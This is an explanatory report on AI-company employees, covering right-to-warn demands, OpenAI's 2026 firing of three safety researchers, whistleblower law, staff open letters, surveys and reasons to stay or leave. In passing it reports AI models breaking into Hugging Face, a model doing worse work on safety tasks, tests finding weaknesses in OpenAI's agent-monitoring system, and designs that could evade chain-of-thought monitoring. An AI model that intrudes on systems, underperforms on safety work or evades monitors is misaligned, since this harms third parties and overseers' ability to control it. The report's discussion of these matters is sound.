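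| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous internal channels; neither is known for offering a route to an independent organisation |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | OpenAI and Anthropic allow some public criticism, but the limits are in dispute |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | No leading company appears to have agreed |

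OpenAI set up its anonymous hotline a few months before the letter and published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. An internal hotline is useful for reporting a manager who skips a test, but much less useful for complaints about the chief executive's strategy, because the people who read the report may have approved that strategy.

Companies have a serious objection to the fourth request. It would let an employee decide that the proper channels had failed, and publishing a secret cannot be undone. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. If staff had a confidential route to an independent expert with real influence, few would have a good reason to publish secrets, so companies that reject the fourth request have all the more reason to grant the second in full.

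### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

Employees without a non-disparagement agreement can still lose their jobs. On October 1, 2026, two days before David Robinson published his essay on OpenAI's culture, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

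OpenAI said it had parted ways with the three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). When the researchers published their side a week later, the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the statement as citing "a thorough investigation" and "clear policies". OpenAI added that its work required a high degree of trust and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

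The researchers addressed their letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a separate explanation for each group.

Korbak needed to communicate closely with the outside investigators to build trust. The investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still working out its rules while the investigation was under way. He made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported his statement that OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details.

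Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Developers can currently catch some bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, but new designs could make this impossible. He said board members and senior executives knew about the work, that he had checked in with his managers, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

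Wang said she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she said, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she said she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. Her explanation did not involve outside organisations.

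All three denied leaking information to the news site The Information for an article about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to limit such designs. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that they accused the company of using pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers.

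Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later described another of OpenAI's suspicions, that model designs had been leaked to an outside expert. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to disappear. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, and Wijk and colleagues list him as one of the three outsiders who had investigated the breach on OpenAI's premises. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

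#### How far the public evidence goes

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three and cited their handling of sensitive information as the reason. OpenAI has not published the rules it says they broke or the findings of its investigation. It also has not said what information it believes they mishandled or who received it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argued that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI has the same advantage in this dispute because it has most of the records.

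Wang's account should be the easiest to check. OpenAI can look up when she asked IT to remove her access, which messages she opened and when she told the executive. If the records support her, she opened one email by mistake, which is a very poor reason to dismiss someone, so the company must have had another. If they show that she read many of the executive's messages, her explanation is wrong.

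The cases of Korbak and Balesni depend more on whether OpenAI's rules were clear. The company could publish the policy in force in August, with any secrets removed. Using disappearing messages doesn't show that the researchers leaked secrets, because a person might use that setting for all private conversations. But a leaker would also want the messages to disappear, and the missing messages can't clear the researchers.

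OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had earlier sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security and received an official warning for it. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claim that the company later called the memo a major reason for dismissing him. The immediate cause was that he had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers, a practice he called "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz thought this could fairly be called firing a whistleblower under false pretences. OpenAI has denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to his departure.

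A third dispute became public in February 2026. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

Critics can reasonably see a pattern of retaliation here, but the leak cases would look much the same if OpenAI enforced secrecy strictly on everyone, because safety researchers share more with outsiders than most of their colleagues do. The evidence of retaliation would be much stronger if people who build products were treated more leniently for similar lapses, for example if an engineer who discussed an unreleased model with a friend at another company got only a warning. No such comparison is public, so retaliation remains possible but unproven.

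The dismissals may frighten other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Those who remain can't see the evidence either, and someone who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague dismissed will find it safest to have fewer conversations. Korbak, Wang and Balesni made this point and asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without conceding anything about their cases.

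#### What has happened since

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but it has not. Later in October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In November, OpenAI included METR among its embedded evaluators.

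On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13, and a promise not to fire people who share safety information. The letter has no legal force, but a company preparing to go public may find it awkward to ignore.

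The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings. If the report is right, nobody outside the company heard about the employees' warnings until after the breach.

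### Why security and open safety work can conflict

Security teams at AI companies try to limit who knows a secret and to record who received it. They have good reason to, because rivals and foreign governments want the designs of the best models. Free Press Journal also reported that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

Safety researchers often need to tell outsiders more. Suppose a company is considering a new kind of model that would do most of its reasoning in a form people can't read. A researcher who wants several companies to agree not to build such models has to describe what the agreement would rule out. Describing it precisely may mean hinting at what their own employer is working on, which is what a competitor would most like to know.

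Both people can then act in good faith and still come into conflict. The researcher removes the details that seem sensitive and sends the rest, believing senior managers support the work. The security officer, who knows rivals could piece together a design from small hints, sees an unapproved disclosure. When a real leak appears in the press, an honest investigator will also start with the people who talk to outsiders most, many of whom will be safety staff.

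Companies could prevent many of these conflicts by appointing someone who can approve a disclosure within hours, and by giving staff a recorded channel for sensitive conversations with outside experts. People speak less freely on a channel their employer can read, so a researcher who wants to criticise management needs a separate route that management doesn't control. But these measures would remove the worst uncertainty about what staff may disclose, and an employee who ignored a quick and clear procedure would have much less excuse.

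### What whistleblower laws protect

California's Senate Bill 53 gives some employees of AI companies more protection than ordinary whistleblower law does. It bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop these employees from reporting certain dangers, and from punishing them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

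The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher such as Korbak would probably qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, probably would not have. It also excludes contractors. The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter, so the law doesn't protect a post on X, an essay in The Atlantic or a private message to METR.

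Many whistleblower laws protect people only if they report a suspected breach of the law, so they do little for an employee whose employer plans something dangerous but lawful. Senate Bill 53 partly addresses this by letting an employee report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

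Much depends on the word "specific". An employee who learned that managers were about to test a model's hacking skills on an unmonitored system with internet access could probably meet the standard. An employee who thought the whole race to superintelligence was reckless probably could not, even if they were right, because their evidence would be mostly argument about the future and the danger might not come from any single decision they could point to. The law therefore fits complaints about conduct much better than the forecasts that many of the best-known resigners have offered.

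A covered employee who sues must first show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is hard for an employer to meet, and in a dispute like the one at OpenAI it could force a company to produce the rules and findings it has kept private. But it helps only people who made a protected report, which does not include discussing a problem with an outside expert.

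Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or to their superiors. Federal securities rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the commission that the company's agreements obstructed such reports. These rules will matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public. Employees of a listed company who believe it has misled investors about safety can lawfully report this, even if the danger itself breaks no law.

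The EU's whistleblower directive goes further by letting workers take a breach of the rules to the public if the authorities fail to act on it, or if the workers reasonably believe the danger is imminent. It also covers contractors and former employees. This comes close to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter, but only for breaches of EU law. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would have protected AI workers across the United States who told the authorities or their employer, but not the press, about serious dangers as well as violations.

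### What silence can mean

An employee who says nothing may be satisfied, afraid, bound by a contract or busy, or may think that arguing with managers in private does more good. Suppose that ten people leave a company with serious worries about its safety. If each has a 5% chance of speaking publicly, because of contracts and fear, there is about a 60% chance that outsiders hear from none of them. If each has a 30% chance, the figure falls to about 3%. Silence would therefore be fairly good evidence that a company's leavers were not worried if worried leavers had a 30% chance of speaking, but nearly worthless if they had a 5% chance.

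Less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former employees from contractual limits on what they could say, several of them signed the "Right to Warn" letter under their own names. The contracts probably explain some of their earlier silence, though other events that month may also have encouraged them to sign. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous even though the exit agreements were no longer a threat to them. It seems more likely that they feared losing a job or a career.

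If fear keeps employees quiet, they should also be more critical anonymously than under their own names. An outside organisation could test this by asking staff the same questions both ways, as long as they trusted it to keep their answers from the company. If most anonymous answers were also favourable, satisfaction would be the best explanation for the silence.

Companies could supply most of the remaining evidence themselves. They could publish their exit agreements and state how many former employees remain under a non-disparagement clause, including senior people with mutual ones. They could also report how many safety concerns their staff raised each year and what happened to the people who raised them. If a company with hundreds of researchers reported no concerns, outsiders would have reason to doubt its reporting channel.

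## Open letters, surveys and retention among those who stay

Most people at AI companies neither resign in public nor talk to reporters, so outsiders have to infer what these employees think from the letters they sign, the surveys they answer and how long they stay. A count of signatures means little without the number of people who could have signed. More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. The best-known staff letters of 2026 drew signatures from a far smaller share of staff.

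### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

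Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a calculation by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures from each company on the first evening by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for it.

| Company | Signatures | People on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |

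LinkedIn is a rough guide to headcount, because anyone can claim to work anywhere and people who leave may not update their profiles. In March, Fortune (2026) cited a report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If it grew steadily towards that target, it had about 6,000 in late July, and the 350 signatures came from about 6% of its staff. The share would be 8% if OpenAI had not grown since March, and 3% if the LinkedIn count was right. Google's figure has a different flaw, because Trask compared signers from all of Google, including a security chief at Google Cloud, with profiles from DeepMind alone.

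By any of these figures, most staff had not signed the statement. Some may have disagreed with it, and others may have thought it too weak or not yet heard of it.

The signers wanted the option of a pause but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. The signatures should therefore not be read as a vote of no confidence in the companies.

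But the signers, more than a thousand insiders including a chief executive, admitted that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In effect, they told the government not to count on any one company to hold back. This supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment, and it gives reason for caution about similar promises from other companies. The belief is also convenient for companies, since it shifts the duty to act to the government.

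The Decoder pointed out that the signers disagreed with one another on matters beyond their single request. Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left comments, which *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces along with the names. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called what the industry was doing "insane and suicidal". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the pace was dangerous yet, but said he had seen it put pressure on companies "to cut corners on safety". Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", one of the few comments to criticise the signer's own employer.

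Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement was far too mild. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either the recent hacks or human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was deliberate and wise, because it let people with different fears sign the same text. He was probably right about the tactics, but the vagueness also makes it harder to infer from a signature what the signer believes.

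About a quarter of the first signers, 267 people, kept their names off the public list. Some may have wanted to avoid attention online, and fear of an employer can't explain every case, since Anthropic and OpenAI supported the statement. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter of 2024 all did so anonymously. If each had independently had a 24% chance of hiding their name, the same rate as the statement's first signers, the chance that all four would do so is about 0.3%. The calculation is crude, because the four may have decided together, but it supports the view that criticising an employer felt riskier than signing something its executives liked.

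Coxon, Robinson and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed also signed Pacing the Frontier. All five had left their companies by early October. Amodei and Pachocki signed it too, but Amodei was still running his company then and Pachocki was still leading research at his. An outsider therefore can't tell from a signature whether the person trusts the company.

### We Will Not Be Divided

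Google and OpenAI staff had published an earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in late February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms. They urged their companies' leaders to "stand together" and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

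The signers believed the Pentagon was telling each company that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). A public list of names would let staff at each company see how many people at the other agreed with them.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the letter had more than 200 signatures on February 27. A day later it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The article added that the organisers had confirmed that the signers were current employees and that some had chosen to stay publicly anonymous. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by March 10.

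OpenAI's 93 signers were about 2% of its 4,500 staff. Google's parent, Alphabet, employs roughly 190,000 people, so its 573 signers were about 0.3% of the workforce. Even if all of them had worked at Google DeepMind, they would have been less than 6% of the people who list it on LinkedIn.

These signers made a request that could have lost their employers a large customer, so they tested their leaders more directly than the signers of Pacing the Frontier did. They still did not accuse those leaders of bad faith, and by asking them to "continue to refuse" they credited them with having refused so far. OpenAI then made its agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed all lawful uses. The 2% of staff who organised had much less power over the company than the nine in ten who had done so in 2023.

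More than 100 Google employees who worked on AI also wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking the company to adopt the same two limits, according to The Decoder. In April, more than 560 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work entirely. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that the signers included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind. The signers warned that the military could use Google's AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons without employees' knowledge, and they were unwilling to rely on limits they could not see anyone enforce.

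Some Google and OpenAI employees also signed, in a personal capacity, in support of Anthropic in its court case against the government. They were helping a competitor, which suggests they cared more about the limits than about which company won the business.

### Alarmed employees who stayed at Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, was one of two senior safety researchers at the company who publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning without also resigning. He wrote that Coxon was right that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Nolan reported that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. In the rest of his post, quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence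 and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He wrote that the nearest thing to a plan is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment research to align the next one better than people can align today's. He said that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he worked at Anthropic because he hoped his research would make a catastrophe less likely. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third safety researcher there, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly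 accurate".

Employees can be alarmed about AI and still be willing to stay. Hubinger judged Anthropic to be sincere but said it did not know how to make superintelligence safe. Quoting only half of his post could make him look like either a loyal employee or a whistleblower. His admission that there was no plan deserves more weight than his praise, because he has a professional and probably a financial interest in Anthropic looking good. But the admission may have carried little risk for him at a company whose chief executive said he mostly agreed with Coxon.

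Newport, a computer scientist, was much more hostile. He wrote that the Anthropic researchers had admitted to building something like a weapon of mass destruction and "declared that they have no interest in stopping". The second claim is unfair to Marks, who said that many of his colleagues wanted to slow down and linked to the statement he had signed asking for the means to do it. A better criticism would be that these researchers' daily work conflicts with what they want.

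Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but gave no figures. The number of famous names on Pacing the Frontier fits his claim. Trask calculated that 4% had signed across the three companies, and Mowshowitz noticed that the share was far higher among the best-known people. But he thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, which alone could produce the pattern.

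### What surveys measure

A survey could test a claim like Marks's much better than an open letter, which only supporters sign. Researchers can survey a random sample of staff and report how many refused to answer. Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, but the survey covered the model's abilities, not whether employees trusted the company.

Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 738 of them (about 17%) responded. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%.

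These results are very weak evidence of how much employees trust an AI company. Many people who publish at such conferences work at universities or at companies that build no frontier models. The questions concerned AI in general, so a researcher could answer 10% while trusting an employer completely, or might think extinction impossible but distrust the employer because of its military contracts. AI Impacts ran the survey before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since hired most of their current employees. The 83% who did not respond may have been less worried than those who did.

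A more useful survey would ask staff to predict what their employer will do. For example, it could ask whether they expect the company to hold back a finished model for six months if its safety team asks for the time. Safety researchers and sales staff might answer very differently. Outsiders could later check some of the predictions against what happened, which they couldn't do with answers to a simple question about trust.

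### Retention and the price of leaving

One advantage of retention figures over letters and surveys is that they record what employees did. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

These estimates cover people who had joined by about early 2023, when Anthropic was still a small company, so a few departures could have changed its figure noticeably. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. Public profiles also don't show whether someone resigned or was dismissed. The figures are too old to show how employees reacted to the events of 2026, including Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

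Newer figures would have their own problem because the companies are growing so fast. If OpenAI goes from 4,500 employees to 8,000 in nine months, much of its staff will have had little time to leave, and its annual turnover could look low for that reason alone. Those employees will also have had little time to learn how the company behaves under pressure.

Money gives people a strong reason to stay whatever they think of the company. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Of this, £87 million was salaries and £168 million was shares, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. The shares averaged about £1.5 million per person. A few very well-paid people may have raised the average, and the accounts record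 the shares' estimated value rather than cash. But an employee who would lose even half of that by leaving early would need a very good reason to go.

Two companies could report the same retention even if their staff differed widely in how much they trusted the leaders. At one hypothetical company, 80% of staff trust the leaders and 20% don't. After two years, 90% of those who trust them and 40% of those who don't have stayed, so the company has kept 80% of its staff. At a second company, only half the staff trust the leaders, and 90% of that half stay. But the shares there are so valuable that 70% of the other half stay too, so this company also keeps 80%. An outsider could not tell from these figures at which company more of the staff trusted the leaders.

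The timing of departures would help separate the two explanations. If worried employees are waiting for their shares, more of them should leave soon after a large block vests. Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, a rise in departures among safety researchers would be a bad sign. Newly rich people also leave for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a rest, so it would be a worse sign if product engineers with similar holdings stayed.

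Moves between AI companies are somewhat more informative than retention, because people who move can usually expect to be paid very well at either company. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost eleven to one. This suggests that people with inside knowledge of the industry preferred Anthropic, but not that its safety record was the reason. OpenAI and DeepMind also had more engineers to lose, and some engineers may have moved because they expected a younger company's shares to rise faster.

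Many job moves have nothing to do with safety. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes people OpenAI recruited that year, including the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes and a leading AI researcher from Meta. A partnerships executive's change of job is poor evidence of how either company handles dangerous models. A useful tally would count safety researchers separately and include moves in both directions.

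The signatures on Pacing the Frontier make a better study possible. On the first day, 867 people signed by name, and most have public job histories. In a year's time, a researcher could check how many still work for the same company and compare them with colleagues who did not sign but had similar jobs and joined at about the same time. If the signers had left at a much higher rate, their alarm about AI probably made them less willing to stay. If the rates were about the same, Hubinger and Marks would look typical of worried employees.

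## Arguments for staying at an AI company and for leaving

Hubinger and Marks have stayed at Anthropic despite fearing what their industry may do, while Coxon shared their fear and left. They disagree less about the danger than about what one employee can achieve and what it is right for them to take part in.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the fullest public accounts of this choice. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, to help Anthropic decide what character and rules to give Claude. He took the job even though he thought that technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

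*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". The guide discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, took a firmer position in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, telling people who had joined AI companies to influence them that they were deluded and should quit.

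### Reasons to stay

A worried employee may reason that the company will fill their job if they leave, and that the next person will probably care less about safety. If both are true, resigning makes the company slightly more dangerous. One of Elmore's readers asked her whether replacement hiring would make things worse if safety-minded staff left in large numbers. She answered that almost nothing would change, because the companies follow their own plans whoever holds those jobs.

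80,000 Hours also thinks "someone else would do it anyway" is a weak argument. A company that offers someone a job has judged them better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, they will probably do more harm than the next candidate would. High salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent, and if they are, less work gets done when someone resigns. These are good objections when the job is making models more capable. For a safety researcher, they are reasons to stay, since the company would probably get less useful work done without its first choice.

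The case for helping a careful company stay at the frontier starts from the premise that someone will build very powerful AI soon. The companies in front will discover its dangers first, set the standards that others copy and have governments' attention. So it is better if one of them is careful, and careful people should help it keep up. Carlsmith accepts a qualified version of this argument. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to publish worrying results, support good regulation and raise the alarm at the right time, and that this probably outweighs what it adds to the race. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones.

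Anthropic used much the same reasoning to justify dropping its pause commitment. It has the same weakness there, because any AI company can believe that it is the careful one. Alberto joked in *The Singularity Paradox* that xAI exists to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. Each new company that distrusts the others also becomes one more competitor for them to worry about.

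In reply to doubts about Anthropic's effect, Carlsmith said he would find today's industry more worrying without it. He admitted that this comparison could mislead, because without Anthropic its staff would be doing other work, and some might be doing it in government or at a nonprofit. He was also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would cripple its business. These concessions leave a modest argument that a careful company does some good as long as being careful doesn't cripple its business. He didn't think his decision depended on this argument, since a person can do useful work at a company that does harm overall.

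Safety researchers have a more specific reason to stay if some dangers appear only in the most capable models and only the developers have full access to those models, because someone then has to study the dangers from inside. 80,000 Hours adds that insiders get more computing power, better equipment for experiments and stronger collaborators.

*A frontier AI company should shut down* disputes this, arguing that many kinds of safety research do not need frontier models. Instead of closing, a company could spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. The point about research is partly right, but some findings concern a particular model. For example, OpenAI learned by studying GPT-6 Astra that the model was doing worse work on safety tasks. A better objection is that METR and other embedded evaluators now get some access to frontier models without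 taking shares in the companies.

Employees can also stay for the money and give it away. If a job at an AI company pays far more than any other, and the donations do more good than the work does harm, the world is better off if the employee stays. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's essay had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity. According to this employee, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff give, on up to half of their shares, and one dollar for every dollar that later staff give, on up to a quarter.

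Elmore answered a similar argument by saying that these people could earn comparable salaries elsewhere. Her critic replied that most would still earn less once rising share prices were included, which is probably true. But the argument was meant to show that the donations outweigh the harm, and an employee who thinks their company could end human life can't easily compare the two. The donations would also be useless if they arrived after a catastrophe.

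### Exit, voice and loyalty

The last common reason for staying is that insiders can change decisions. Companies make many safety decisions before outsiders hear of them. Employees know about some of these, and executives need employees' cooperation, so a worried person may be able to do more good inside than outside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* (2026) reports that current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained "meaningful clarifications and commitments". But the organisation's longer guide warns that speaking up will often make no difference or could backfire, and that the hope of changing a company's culture should not be a big reason to join.

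The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

Hirschman saw that exit can strengthen or weaken voice. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. But the people who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. When a state school declines, for example, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it may be the first to move their children to a private one. The school then has fewer pupils but faces less pressure to improve.

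In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back by threatening to leave. They had other jobs to go to, acted together and named their condition. A single safety researcher who hints at resigning has much less power, particularly if managers know that a large block of the researcher's shares will vest soon. A threat also has to be conditional, because managers can't change the decision of someone who is certain to leave or certain to stay.

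Alberto warned that if the most worried employees leave first, those who remain will be the ones who most want to build superhuman AI, and they will speed up. If he is right, a series of principled resignations could make a company more reckless. Elmore would answer that the worried employees were not slowing it down anyway.

Hirschman also pointed out that people can't completely leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. A customer who switches soap brands is no longer affected by the old one, but a researcher who resigns from OpenAI is still affected by its models. This gives worried employees a reason to stay that gets stronger as the company gets worse, because it seems to need them more. Hirschman saw the same reasoning among American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them.

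Employees' influence may also shrink, because it depends on the company needing their labour, and the companies are trying to automate that labour. 80,000 Hours tells staff that their influence "may disappear soon". Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. If this continues, a threat to resign will matter least when the models are most dangerous, so employees have a reason to use their influence now, by leaving if necessary.

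But employees could also use their influence now by organising inside the company, so the argument supports acting early. The people who sign off on the most dangerous models may also matter a great deal late in AI development, even if the company needs few other people by then. Someone who already holds such a post therefore has a good reason to stay. A junior researcher who hopes to hold one in three years has a much weaker reason to stay, because companies restrict their most sensitive information to fewer people as the stakes rise.

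### Reasons to leave

The simplest argument for leaving is that nobody yet knows how to make extremely capable AI safe, and most jobs at a frontier developer speed up its arrival, leaving the world less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours calls this argument very powerful and applies it to sales, marketing and fundraising as well as research, since a richer company can build faster. The organisation's rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that could transform the world.

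Safety work may have this effect too. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn those models into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models easier to control but also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell.

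The main reply is that a delay now could make later progress more abrupt. If chip factories kept expanding while AI research slowed, researchers who resumed later would have far more computing power and might advance faster than anyone could manage. This is possible, but it depends on chipmakers continuing to expand while AI companies buy less. One person also has little effect on the pace. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more would have increased the total by one part in 6,000. By the same arithmetic, one person's contribution to safety also seems small, unless far fewer people work on it.

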